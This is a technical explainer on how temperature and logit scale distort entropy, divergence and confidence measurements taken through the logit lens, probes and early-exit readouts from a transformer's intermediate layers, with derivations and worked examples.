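# How temperature and scale affect probabilities read from inside a model

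## Reading probabilities from inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. It produces these probabilities after dozens of layers have each altered an internal vector of numbers. Researchers can also extract probabilities from the vector partway through. They use these earlier probabilities to say when a model "becomes confident": at which layer it has settled on the next word, whether an easy input needs the whole network, or how early in working through a maths problem the model's internal state predicts whether its answer will be right.

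A readout is any map that turns an internal state into a probability distribution. The readouts described here all compute raw scores and then convert them into probabilities. The overall size of the scores strongly affects how confident the probabilities look, and at an intermediate layer usually nobody has chosen that size.

### The path of one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025) is the standard account of how they work. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each embedding has 1,600 entries.

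The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which works on one position alone. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that if $h_\ell$ is the vector on entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer computes,

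$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A vector from layer 20 therefore has the same number of entries as the final one, so any operation that accepts the final vector also accepts the earlier one.

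After the last layer come three more steps. The final normalisation rescales the vector. In its LayerNorm form it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned gain $g$ and offset $b$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + b.$$

(Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction of the mean.) Next the model multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that produces one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits, $z$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

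$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since the ratio of two probabilities is $p_i/p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. Adding five to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but doubling every logit squares the ratios, so a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1.

Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. This puts direct pressure on the size of the final logits, because logits that are too large increase the penalty when the model is wrong, and logits that are too small increase it when the model is right. Ordinary training puts no such pressure on logits at layer 20, because they don't exist until a researcher computes them.

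### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, computed them for GPT-2. The method, which the post named the logit lens, applies the model's own last steps to an intermediate vector:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens needs no training and only a single pass through the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes it as setting the contributions of all the remaining layers to zero. The result is what the model would output if it skipped those layers.

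nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every second layer. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came tokens of roughly the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. Following "an aut", one intermediate readout put "oreceptor" on top before the model arrived at "oregressive". Following "175", the readout passed through "million" and ended on a comma, though the true word was "billion". The approach to the final answer was gradual in most cases but not in all. In a text that called for a repeat of the rare word "plasma", the correct token reached the top only in the last few layers.

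A network could rotate its vectors between one layer and the next and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then produce meaningless output. The post offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not rotate its vectors this way. Each layer adds to the vector, so its directions tend to keep their meaning, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. The lens does fail on some later models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

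The post used several measures of convergence, some of which are better evidence than others. One was the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model finally ranks first. By the middle layers, that token was usually near the top. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number cannot change their ranks, so this finding does not depend on how large the intermediate logits are. The plots also coloured each cell by the logit of its top token, which tended to rise steadily with depth, but this measure does depend on the size of the logits. nostalgebraist cautioned that the mid-layer probabilities "may not be perfectly calibrated", which later users of the lens have not always mentioned.

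The lens is still in everyday use. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose *PatchLens* lets people without a technical background try it in a browser, describe the conventional display as a heatmap over layers and token positions. Each cell shows the top token, with a colour for its probability, its rank or the entropy. The usual summary is that predictions start vague and end sharp. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a path from "diffuse early predictions to sharp final outputs", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports much the same pattern, with exceptions. Both describe the shape of a distribution, which changes with the scale of the logits.

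### Early-exit classifiers and probes

To save computation, engineers use a different readout, attaching extra classifiers, or exits, to intermediate layers and letting the network stop at the first one that is confident enough. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, give the common rule, which is to stop at exit $m$ if $\max_k f^m_k(x) > \tau$, where $f^m_k(x)$ is the probability that exit $m$ gives to class $k$ and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the user. A higher threshold generally improves accuracy but requires more computation. The technique began in image recognition and is now also used in language models. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses the unembedding as the exit at each layer, restricted to the few tokens that are valid labels, so its method is similar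 to the logit lens with a stopping rule added. Scale directly affects where such a system stops, because if the logits at one exit are large, inputs will leave there whether or not the answers are good.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a frozen model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, which learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. Problems of scale don't affect this result, because it measures error rates. Many newer probes, however, are useful for the probabilities they give. The "confidence probe" in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) takes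 the internal states of a reasoning model at each step and outputs the probability that its final answer will be correct. When a probe learns $W$, it also learns a scale, but one suited to its training data. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which studied probes on factual questions, found that the probe's ranking of answers carried over to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but its probability scale did not.

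### Temperature, entropy and the other measures

Temperature is the positive number $T$ by which one divides all the logits before the softmax:

$$p^{(T)} = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T), \qquad \beta = 1/T.$$

A higher temperature gives a flatter distribution. The factor $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that changing the temperature is equivalent to raising every probability to the power $\beta$ and renormalising. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 reduces the ratio between them from nine to three, which makes the probabilities 75% and 25%. As $T$ grows towards infinity, the distribution becomes uniform, and as $T$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the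 top token. Changing the temperature does not change the order of the tokens, so it does not affect accuracy.

Most people know temperature as a setting that makes a chatbot's wording more or less varied, but its use for checking probabilities is older. In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed testing a set of yes-or-no forecasts by estimating $\beta$ and checking whether it differs from one. The modern procedure similarly uses held-out data with known answers to find the fitted temperature, which is the $T$ that minimises a stated loss on that data, most often the average negative log-probability of the correct answer.

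Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ tokens are equally likely. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the maximum is about 10.8 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If the logits are fixed and not all equal, entropy rises with temperature.

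Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is the average extra log-loss from predicting with $q$ when the outcomes really follow $p$. In work on layers, $p$ is usually the model's final distribution and $q$ is the one from an intermediate layer. KL divergence is zero only if the two are identical, and it has no upper limit. It is not a distance, because swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value. nostalgebraist first described the plots as showing a jump followed by a smooth approach to the output, but later withdrew the picture of a path through space because KL divergence is not a distance.

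Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) repairs the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

It treats both distributions alike and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

Confidence is the probability that a readout gives to its top choice:

$$c = \max_i p_i.$$

The top token's probability does not show which token it is. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) used the logit lens on language models that label news as real or fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than A or B, so the study also computed confidence over the two letters alone.

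A readout is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Writing $\hat y$ for the top choice and $y$ for the correct answer, the condition is

$$P(\hat y = y \mid c) = c.$$

When a readout gives 70% to its top choice, that choice should be correct 70% of the time. "Correct" can mean that the choice matches the true label or, in some work on intermediate layers, that it matches the model's own final output. A readout may pass one of these tests and fail the other.

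Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|.$$

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its probabilities carry no information about the input. Kubaty and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated because it answers 50% for every input on a task with two equally common classes.

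### Small logits or missing information

Suppose the logit lens at layer 10 gives its top token a probability of 20%. The vector at that layer may not yet contain the information needed to distinguish the token from its rivals. Or it may contain that information, and the lens may rank the tokens correctly, but the logits are so small that the softmax produces a flat distribution. Every probability is the same in both cases, so we can't use any entropy or divergence computed from those probabilities to distinguish them.

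This can happen even after the final normalisation brings every vector to a standard size, because a logit also depends on the vector's direction. If a normalised vector points mostly along directions to which the unembedding gives little weight, its logits will be close together.

Checking how often the top token is correct can distinguish the two explanations. If layer 10's top token is correct in about 20% of such cases, the low confidence was accurate. If it is correct in 80% of them, the readout was underconfident, and a temperature below one will sharpen it without changing the token ranking. If multiplying the logits by a positive constant would remove a difference in entropy, divergence or confidence between two layers, that difference is a temperature confound.

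The error can also go in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) removed layers from the language model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and refitted a single temperature to what remained. The fitted temperature was 1.03 for the full model, which is almost no correction, but as high as 1.91 for the shortened model, so the shortened model's raw probabilities were much too sharp. They argue that shortening a model causes this miscalibration by giving its last steps a vector unlike any they received in training, and that studies of depth have been mistaking the miscalibration for missing computation.

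If a distribution stays flat after the temperature is corrected, this readout cannot extract the answer from that layer, but the information may still be there in a form the unembedding does not pick up. Lincroft and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a token that ranks first at layer 10, because later layers may overwrite it.

Published claims about when a model becomes confident differ in how much they depend on the scale of the logits. If the token the model finally predicts ranks first from layer 20 onward, it does so at any temperature. But if entropy drops sharply at layer 20, or confidence passes 0.9 there, this may reflect a change in the prediction or only a change in the scale of the logits. Claims based on entropy or confidence may therefore not hold after the scale is corrected.

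## How temperature moves entropy, divergence and confidence

For a readout with logits $z$, write the distribution at inverse temperature $\beta$ as

$$q_\beta = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta z).$$

At $\beta = 1$ the readout is unchanged. As $\beta$ rises, it sharpens at a rate that depends on the logits and can be derived exactly with calculus.

### The rates of change

Write $Z(\beta) = \sum_i e^{\beta z_i}$ for the denominator of the softmax, so that $\log q_{\beta,i} = \beta z_i - \log Z(\beta)$. Write $E_\beta[z]$ for the mean logit, which is the average logit of a token drawn from $q_\beta$. Differentiating $\log Z$ once gives this mean, and differentiating it again gives the variance:

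$$\frac{d\log Z}{d\beta} = E_\beta[z], \qquad \frac{d^2\log Z}{d\beta^2} = \mathrm{Var}_\beta(z).$$

The rate for confidence follows at once. The top token has log-probability $\beta z_{\max} - \log Z(\beta)$, so

$$\frac{d\log p_{\max}}{d\beta} = z_{\max} - E_\beta[z].$$

The proportional growth of the confidence equals the gap between the top logit and the mean logit. That gap cannot be negative, so scaling up never lowers confidence. It shrinks as the top token gains probability, because the mean logit moves toward the top one. The same formula holds for any other token with its own logit in place of $z_{\max}$, so scaling up raises the probability of tokens whose logits are above the mean and lowers it for those below.

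For entropy, substitute the log-probabilities into the definition to get $H(q_\beta) = \log Z(\beta) - \beta E_\beta[z]$. When one differentiates this, the two terms in $E_\beta[z]$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(z).$$

Mattei and Loureiro show that entropy falls as the scale $\beta$ increases. The rate depends on how much the logits vary among the tokens that are likely under the readout, since a token with almost no probability adds almost nothing to the variance. For the logits $(2,1,0,0)$ at $\beta = 1$, the variance is 0.577, so a 10% increase in scale lowers entropy by roughly 0.06 nats.

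Replacing entropy with another measure of spread does not avoid this. Mattei and Loureiro cite Marshall and Olkin's 1965 result that, for every $k$, the $k$ most likely tokens together hold at least as much probability after scaling up as before. The top probability, the Rényi entropies (a family that includes the ordinary one) and the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability therefore all move toward greater certainty or stay the same.

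This result applies to a single distribution. Mean entropy over many positions in a text also falls as $\beta$ rises, because the entropy at each position falls. But the entropy of the averaged distribution can rise, and so can the entropy of whole generated sequences. Mattei and Loureiro built a toy model that generates two binary tokens, and over part of the temperature range, lowering the temperature raises the entropy of the pair. This happens because the model more often picks a first token that makes the second hard to predict.

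### Same ranking, different scale

In an example with a four-token vocabulary, the final layer has logits $(4,2,0,0)$ and an intermediate layer has $(2,1,0,0)$. Both layers rank the tokens the same way, but the intermediate log-odds between any two tokens are half the final ones.

Confidence rises from 61% at the intermediate layer to 85% at the final one, and entropy falls from 1.049 nats to 0.515. The KL divergence from the final distribution to the intermediate one is 0.157 nats, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.044. Plotted against depth, these numbers would make it look as though the model had not yet settled on a prediction at the intermediate layer.

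Dividing the intermediate logits by a temperature of 0.5 turns them into $(4,2,0,0)$. All the differences from the final layer then vanish, so they were all temperature confounds. The later layers had nothing left to compute about the tokens or their relative standing. Any rule that treats a prediction as settled once the JSD drops below a fixed value also depends on scale in this way.

### Why large vocabularies make thresholds so sensitive

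The problem is worse with a large vocabulary than with four tokens. If one token leads each of 100,000 equal rivals by a logit margin of 8, its odds against any single rival are about 3,000 to 1, but its probability is only 2.9% because the rivals' small probabilities add up. Doubling the scale raises the margin to 16 and the token's probability to 98.9%. Entropy drops from 11.31 nats, close to the maximum of 11.51, to 0.19.

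With $N$ equal rivals and a margin of $m$, the confidence is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\beta m}} = \sigma(\beta m - \log N),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. The scaled margin has to pay off the logarithm of the number of rivals before confidence reaches one half. For 100,000 rivals that logarithm is 11.5. A margin of 8 falls short by 3.5, and a margin of 16 overshoots by 4.5, which on the logistic curve is the distance from near zero to near one.

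A larger vocabulary moves the midpoint of the logistic curve to a larger $\beta m$ without changing the curve's width. The same percentage change in scale is then a larger change in $\beta m$, so it has more effect on confidence near the midpoint. Raising confidence from 50% to 90% requires doubling the scale with nine rivals, but only a 19% increase with 100,000. Near the midpoint, a 1% change in scale moves confidence by about half a percentage point with nine rivals and by nearly three points with 100,000. So if a readout's logits grew by a fifth from one layer to the next, with no change in their pattern, its confidence could cross a threshold of 0.9 and give the appearance of a sudden commitment.

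In a real vocabulary, most tokens score far below the leading few. When the context leaves only three or four plausible words, the readout behaves like a classifier with only a few classes. The distortion is worst when a long tail of tokens still holds much of the probability, as is often the case in early and middle layers read through the logit lens.

Increasing the scale can also make a token's probability rise and then fall. With the same 100,000 rivals and the leader at logit 8, a runner-up at logit 7 has a probability of about 1% at $\beta = 1$, 14% at $\beta = 1.7$ and under 5% at $\beta = 3$. Its probability rises until the probability-weighted mean logit passes 7, then falls. A plot of that probability over layers of increasing scale would look as if the network had first promoted the token and then suppressed it, although it stayed in second place throughout.

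### When rescaling changes which input looks more confident

A single temperature for the whole layer preserves the order of tokens, but it is guaranteed to preserve the order of inputs by confidence only when there are two classes. The confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-\beta m})$, which increases with the margin $m$ at every positive $\beta$, so the input with the larger margin always has the higher confidence.

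With three or more classes the hope fails. Consider two inputs, each with four possible tokens, and write the logits relative to the top one:

| | Logits relative to the top | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | $0, -0.5, -6, -6$ | 0.620 | 0.731 |
| Input B | $0, -1.5, -1.5, -1.5$ | 0.599 | 0.870 |

Confidence is slightly higher for input A than for input B at $T = 1$, but much higher for B at $T = 0.5$, with the order reversing at a temperature of about 0.91. The entropy order also reverses. A has lower entropy than B at $T = 1$ (0.684 nats against 1.114) and higher entropy at $T = 0.5$ (0.582 against 0.529).

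The derivative explains the difference in speed. At $\beta = 1$, A's top logit is only 0.21 above the probability-weighted mean logit, because A's one close rival holds most of the remaining probability. For B the distance is 0.60, so its confidence grows nearly three times as fast. More generally, how much each rival affects confidence depends on the temperature. At very low temperatures only the closest rival matters, and ranking inputs by confidence amounts to ranking them by the margin between the top two logits. At very high temperatures all rivals count equally, and the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the unweighted mean. A's top logit has a smaller margin than B's over its closest rival but a larger one over the unweighted mean.

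How often such swaps happen is disputed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, gives a similar three-class example but argues that swaps are very rare, because the confidence curves of two inputs meet, if at all, only at isolated temperatures. The crossings are isolated, but once the temperature has passed one, the order stays reversed (at least until another crossing), as it does for A and B at every temperature below 0.91. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs of inputs cross between $T = 1$ and the fitted temperature.

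Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers using AUROC, the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. A single temperature can change AUROC only by changing how inputs rank by confidence. Fitting one improved AUROC in most of the models, but tended to lower it in those whose fitted temperature was above 1. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the margin over the closest rival class is a better guide to correctness than the long tail of unlikely classes, and lower temperatures give that margin more weight.

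The method in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) relies on the same effect. It returns every label whose probability passes a cutoff, and the cutoff is the same for all inputs. In the paper's experiments, these sets were smaller after temperature scaling. If temperature never changed the order of label probabilities across inputs, moving the cutoff alone would produce the same sets. Kubaty and colleagues use a four-class example to show that rescaling an exit in an early-exit network can change which inputs have the highest confidence at that exit.

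Scores taken directly from the logits avoid the problem. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that temperature is irrelevant when the score is the top logit or the margin between the top two. Temperature multiplies both by $\beta$, so inputs that share a $\beta$ keep their order. Layers with different scales have different $\beta$, so these scores are safe only for comparisons within one layer.

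### Splitting a KL divergence into temperature and the rest

In the four-token example, temperature accounted for all the divergence between the layers. Usually it accounts for only part, and with KL divergence we can separate that part exactly.

Let $p$ be the model's final distribution at some token position and $q_\beta$ the rescaled distribution from an intermediate layer with logits $z$. Then

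$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\beta) = -H(p) - \beta E_p[z] + \log Z(\beta),$$

where $E_p[z]$ is the mean of the *intermediate* logits when one draws tokens from the *final* distribution. The derivative is

$$\frac{d}{d\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\beta) = E_\beta[z] - E_p[z],$$

and the second derivative is the variance of the logits, which is positive unless all the logits are equal. The divergence therefore has at most one minimum. At the minimum $\beta^*$ the two means agree:

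$$E_{\beta^*}[z] = E_p[z].$$

Now compare the divergence before and after the correction:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_1) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\beta^*}) = (\beta^*-1)\,E_p[z] - \log Z(\beta^*) + \log Z(1).$$

The right-hand side depends on $p$ only through the mean logit. Since $q_{\beta^*}$ has the same mean logit, one can put $E_{\beta^*}[z]$ in its place, and the expression is then precisely the divergence from $q_{\beta^*}$ to $q_1$. This gives

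$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_1) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\beta^*})}_{\text{remainder}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\beta^*}\,\|\,q_1)}_{\text{temperature part}}.$$

Multiplying $z$ by the positive factor $\beta^*$ removes the temperature part and leaves the remainder, which no rescaling can remove. The remainder does not depend on the layer's original scale, because doubling $z$ halves $\beta^*$ and leaves their product unchanged. It covers tokens in the wrong order and tokens in the right order with the wrong relative spacing.

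Both parts appear if the final logits stay at $(4,2,0,0)$ but the intermediate layer has $(2,0,1,0)$, which ranks the right token first and the wrong one second. The raw divergence is 0.257 nats. The best $\beta$ is 1.62, which leaves a remainder of 0.179 and a temperature part of 0.078. So about 30% of the divergence between these layers comes from scale, and the rest comes from the wrong token in second place.

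A positive, finite $\beta^*$ does not always exist. If the final distribution $p$ favours tokens to which the intermediate layer gives below-average logits, the best value is $\beta = 0$, and a uniform guess beats the readout at any positive scale. If $p$ puts all its probability on the readout's top token, increasing the scale always helps, so $\beta^*$ is infinite. This second case is rare when $p$ is a softmax output but common when the target is a single true label, so it makes little sense to fit a separate temperature to every labelled example.

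Matching the mean logit also ties entropy to divergence. Substituting it into the formulas for $H(q_{\beta^*})$ and the remainder gives

$$H(q_{\beta^*}) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\beta^*}).$$

At its own best temperature, an intermediate readout has at least as much entropy as the final distribution, and the excess equals the remaining divergence. In the example with the wrong runner-up, the raw entropy exceeds the final entropy by 0.534 nats. After the temperature correction, the excess is 0.179 nats, equal to the remaining divergence. Corrected entropy and KL curves therefore give the same information about how far a layer is from the output.

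In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, which studies one language model learning to imitate another, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove the entropy identity for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the model being imitated and $q$ is the imitator. For $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, the same argument gives only a condition on the spread of the log-probabilities, and the imitator can end up with more or less entropy than its teacher. A study that reports an intermediate layer's divergence in this second direction therefore cannot use the split above.

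### One temperature for many tokens

Researchers usually fit one temperature per layer, shared by thousands of token positions. The minimum then requires only that the *average* mismatch be zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(E_{q_{\beta^*,t}}[z_t] - E_{p_t}[z_t]\Big) = 0.$$

At a single position $t$, the split has a third term, $(\beta^*-1)\big(E_{p_t}[z_t] - E_{q_{\beta^*,t}}[z_t]\big)$, which may be positive or negative. These terms average to zero over positions, so the two-term split is exact for the mean divergence but not for an individual token. Zucchet and Linderman make the same distinction for their entropy identity, which holds on average when all contexts share one scale and holds for each context when each has its own temperature.

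A shared temperature also tends to understate how much of the divergence is due to scale. Suppose a layer gives logits $(2,1,0,0)$ at two positions. At the first, the final logits are $(4,2,0,0)$, so the right correction is $\beta = 2$. At the second, they are also $(2,1,0,0)$, so no correction is needed. Correcting each position separately removes the entire mean divergence of 0.079 nats. The best shared value is $\beta = 1.38$, which is too small for the first position and too large for the second. It removes only 0.034 nats, and the remaining 0.045 looks like missing information even though it is due to scale. The divergence that remains after a shared correction is therefore an upper limit on what would remain after correcting each token separately.

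The same arithmetic applies to fitting against true labels. A label is a distribution with zero entropy, so at the fitted temperature, average entropy equals average log-loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that made temperature scaling popular for neural networks, shows this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. As training went on, the raw entropy of the network's predictions fell steadily and the fitted temperature rose to compensate. After rescaling, entropy and loss on the validation set coincided. The paper also proves that temperature scaling gives the highest-entropy predictions for which the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the predicted probabilities. There is only one temperature because this single constraint applies to the average over all examples.

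Zucchet and Linderman found the same equality in language models after ordinary pretraining, without a separate calibration step. Training sets the scale of only the final logits, so we have no reason to expect $\beta^* = 1$ for the logit lens at an intermediate layer.

### Temperature as the smallest change

Mattei and Loureiro give a reason to describe one term of the split as "temperature", because they show that tempering corrects a readout's sharpness with the smallest change to the distribution, as measured by KL divergence. Let $q$ be a distribution with a unique top token and no zero probabilities, and let $h$ be a target entropy. Among all distributions $r$ with $H(r) = h$, the one that minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,q)$ is a tempered version of $q$. In information geometry, this distribution is the information projection of $q$ onto the set of distributions with entropy $h$.

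They illustrate it with three classes and a target entropy of 0.9 nats. Setting $\beta \approx 0.37$ flattens the sharp distribution $(0.01, 0.09, 0.9)$ to reach the target, and $\beta \approx 3.98$ sharpens the flat one $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$. Each result is as close to the original distribution as the entropy target allows, but the theorem guarantees this only when closeness is measured by KL divergence. They trace a version of the theorem to 1978.

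For a layer, this means the temperature part $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\beta^*}\,\|\,q_1)$ is the smallest divergence from the raw readout of any distribution with the corrected entropy. The split therefore attributes to temperature only the divergence needed to correct the sharpness.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the top token, apart from adding a constant to all of them, which doesn't affect the probabilities. If correcting a layer with a more general matrix lowers the divergence further, the improvement is not simply a matter of scale, because the matrix can change which token the layer predicts. Nonlinear corrections can be more flexible and still preserve the order of the logits. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* describes one that subtracts the mean from each input's logits and divides the result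 by its norm before the softmax. Multiplying the logits by a positive factor then leaves the confidence unchanged, but any information their size carried about the difficulty of the input is lost.

### Which measures depend on scale

A scale-free measure can still leave out useful information. Top-1 agreement is the same whether the top token leads by 0.001 logits or by 10, and a token can rank first at a layer whose distribution is almost uniform. But if two layers differ in a scale-free measure, the difference cannot come from multiplying the logits by a positive constant.

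| Measure | What happens as $\beta$ rises | Scale-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 token, accuracy, top-1 agreement with the final layer | Nothing | Yes |
| Rank of a given token, order of all the logits | Nothing | Yes |
| Ratio of one logit gap to another | Nothing | Yes |
| KL from the final distribution, minimised over $\beta$ (the remainder) | Nothing | Yes |
| Top logit, margin between the top two logits | Multiplied by $\beta$; inputs that share a $\beta$ keep their order | No, except for ranking inputs within one readout |
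| Confidence | Rises | No |
| Entropy and similar measures of spread | Falls | No |
| Probability of a token other than the top one | May rise and then fall | No |
| KL from the final distribution, log-loss | Falls to a single minimum, then rises | No |
| JSD from the final distribution | May rise or fall, up to a limit of $\log 2$ | No |
| Expected calibration error | May rise or fall | No |
| Ranking of inputs by confidence or entropy | May change with three or more classes | No, except with two classes |

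## What sets the scale of the logits at each layer

A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised state and the token's row of the unembedding. This equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The token's row is the same at every layer, and the final normalisation gives the state nearly the same length at every layer, so differences in logit scale between layers come mostly from the angle.

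### Lengths and angles

Let the state $h$ have $d$ entries, and let $\hat h = (h-\mu)/\sigma$ be the state just before LayerNorm applies the gain $g$ and offset $b$. The squared entries of $\hat h$ add up to $d$, so its length is $\sqrt d$, which is 40 in the largest GPT-2. Multiplying $h$ by ten also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ten, which leaves $\hat h$ unchanged. Growth of the residual stream therefore cannot by itself sharpen a normalised readout.

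The gain multiplies each entry of $\hat h$ separately, but applying it to the token's row $w_i$ instead gives the same logit. With $\tilde w_i = g \odot w_i$,

$$z_i = \tilde w_i\cdot\hat h + w_i\cdot b = \sqrt d\,\|\tilde w_i\|\cos\theta_i + w_i\cdot b.$$

The last term does not depend on the state, and models with RMSNorm usually have no offset and so no such term.

Some of each row has no effect on the probabilities. The average of all the rows adds the same amount to every logit, so we can subtract it from each of them. Call the resulting matrix $\tilde W$. Its singular value decomposition gives $d$ perpendicular directions $v_k$ in the space of states, each with a singular value $s_k$, the length of the logit vector produced by one unit of state along $v_k$. Leaving the offset aside,

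$$\|\tilde W\hat h\|^2 = \sum_k s_k^2\,(v_k\cdot\hat h)^2, \qquad \sum_k (v_k\cdot\hat h)^2 = d.$$

The second sum is fixed, so a state can have large logits only if much of its length lies along directions with large singular values.

In a simplified model, some directions affect the logits and the rest do not. The visible share, $f$, is the fraction of the squared length of $\hat h$ that lies in the directions that affect the logits. If the visible part keeps its direction, every logit is proportional to $\sqrt f$. If the visible share rises from 10% at one layer to 40% at a later one, the logits double, which raised confidence from 61% to 85% in the earlier four-token example. That whole increase is a temperature confound, even though the readout normalised both states to the same length. In practice, the visible part usually changes direction too, so the ranking changes along with the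 scale.

Training can set the scale of the final logits through both lengths and angles. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, trained image classifiers with a high temperature built into the softmax. The networks' logits grew rapidly during training, which compensated for the temperature. Logits can grow because the last weight matrix and the states it multiplies have larger singular values, or because the main directions of the two line up more closely. This alignment became strong early in training in the high-temperature networks but stayed negligible in ordinary ones.

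The size of the weights also affects the scale of the logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) studied networks that memorise their training data long before they generalise. Raising the weight norm by 15% made this delay 3.4 times as long. The study then divided the logits by a fixed temperature while holding the weight norm constant. Across a grid of norms and temperatures, the delay depended on the resulting logit scale.

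### Why the residual stream grows

Most current language models are pre-norm transformers, in which each component receives a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its unnormalised output to the original. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason why the stream then grows. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length one, the vectors are perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add up to $L$ and the stream has a length of about $\sqrt L$. A later layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite the stream, so the outputs tend to grow as well.

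According to *Peri-LN* (2025), the variance of the state in a pre-norm model rises linearly with depth before training but can rise exponentially with depth after training. In the older post-norm design, which normalises the stream itself after each addition, the variance stays roughly constant.

The amount of growth also depends on design details. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters. A pre-norm model using the paper's method ended with 4 times the variance of the standard version and 14 times that of a version designed to suppress growth. A factor of 14 in variance is a factor of 3.7 in length, and the final normalisation removes this difference.

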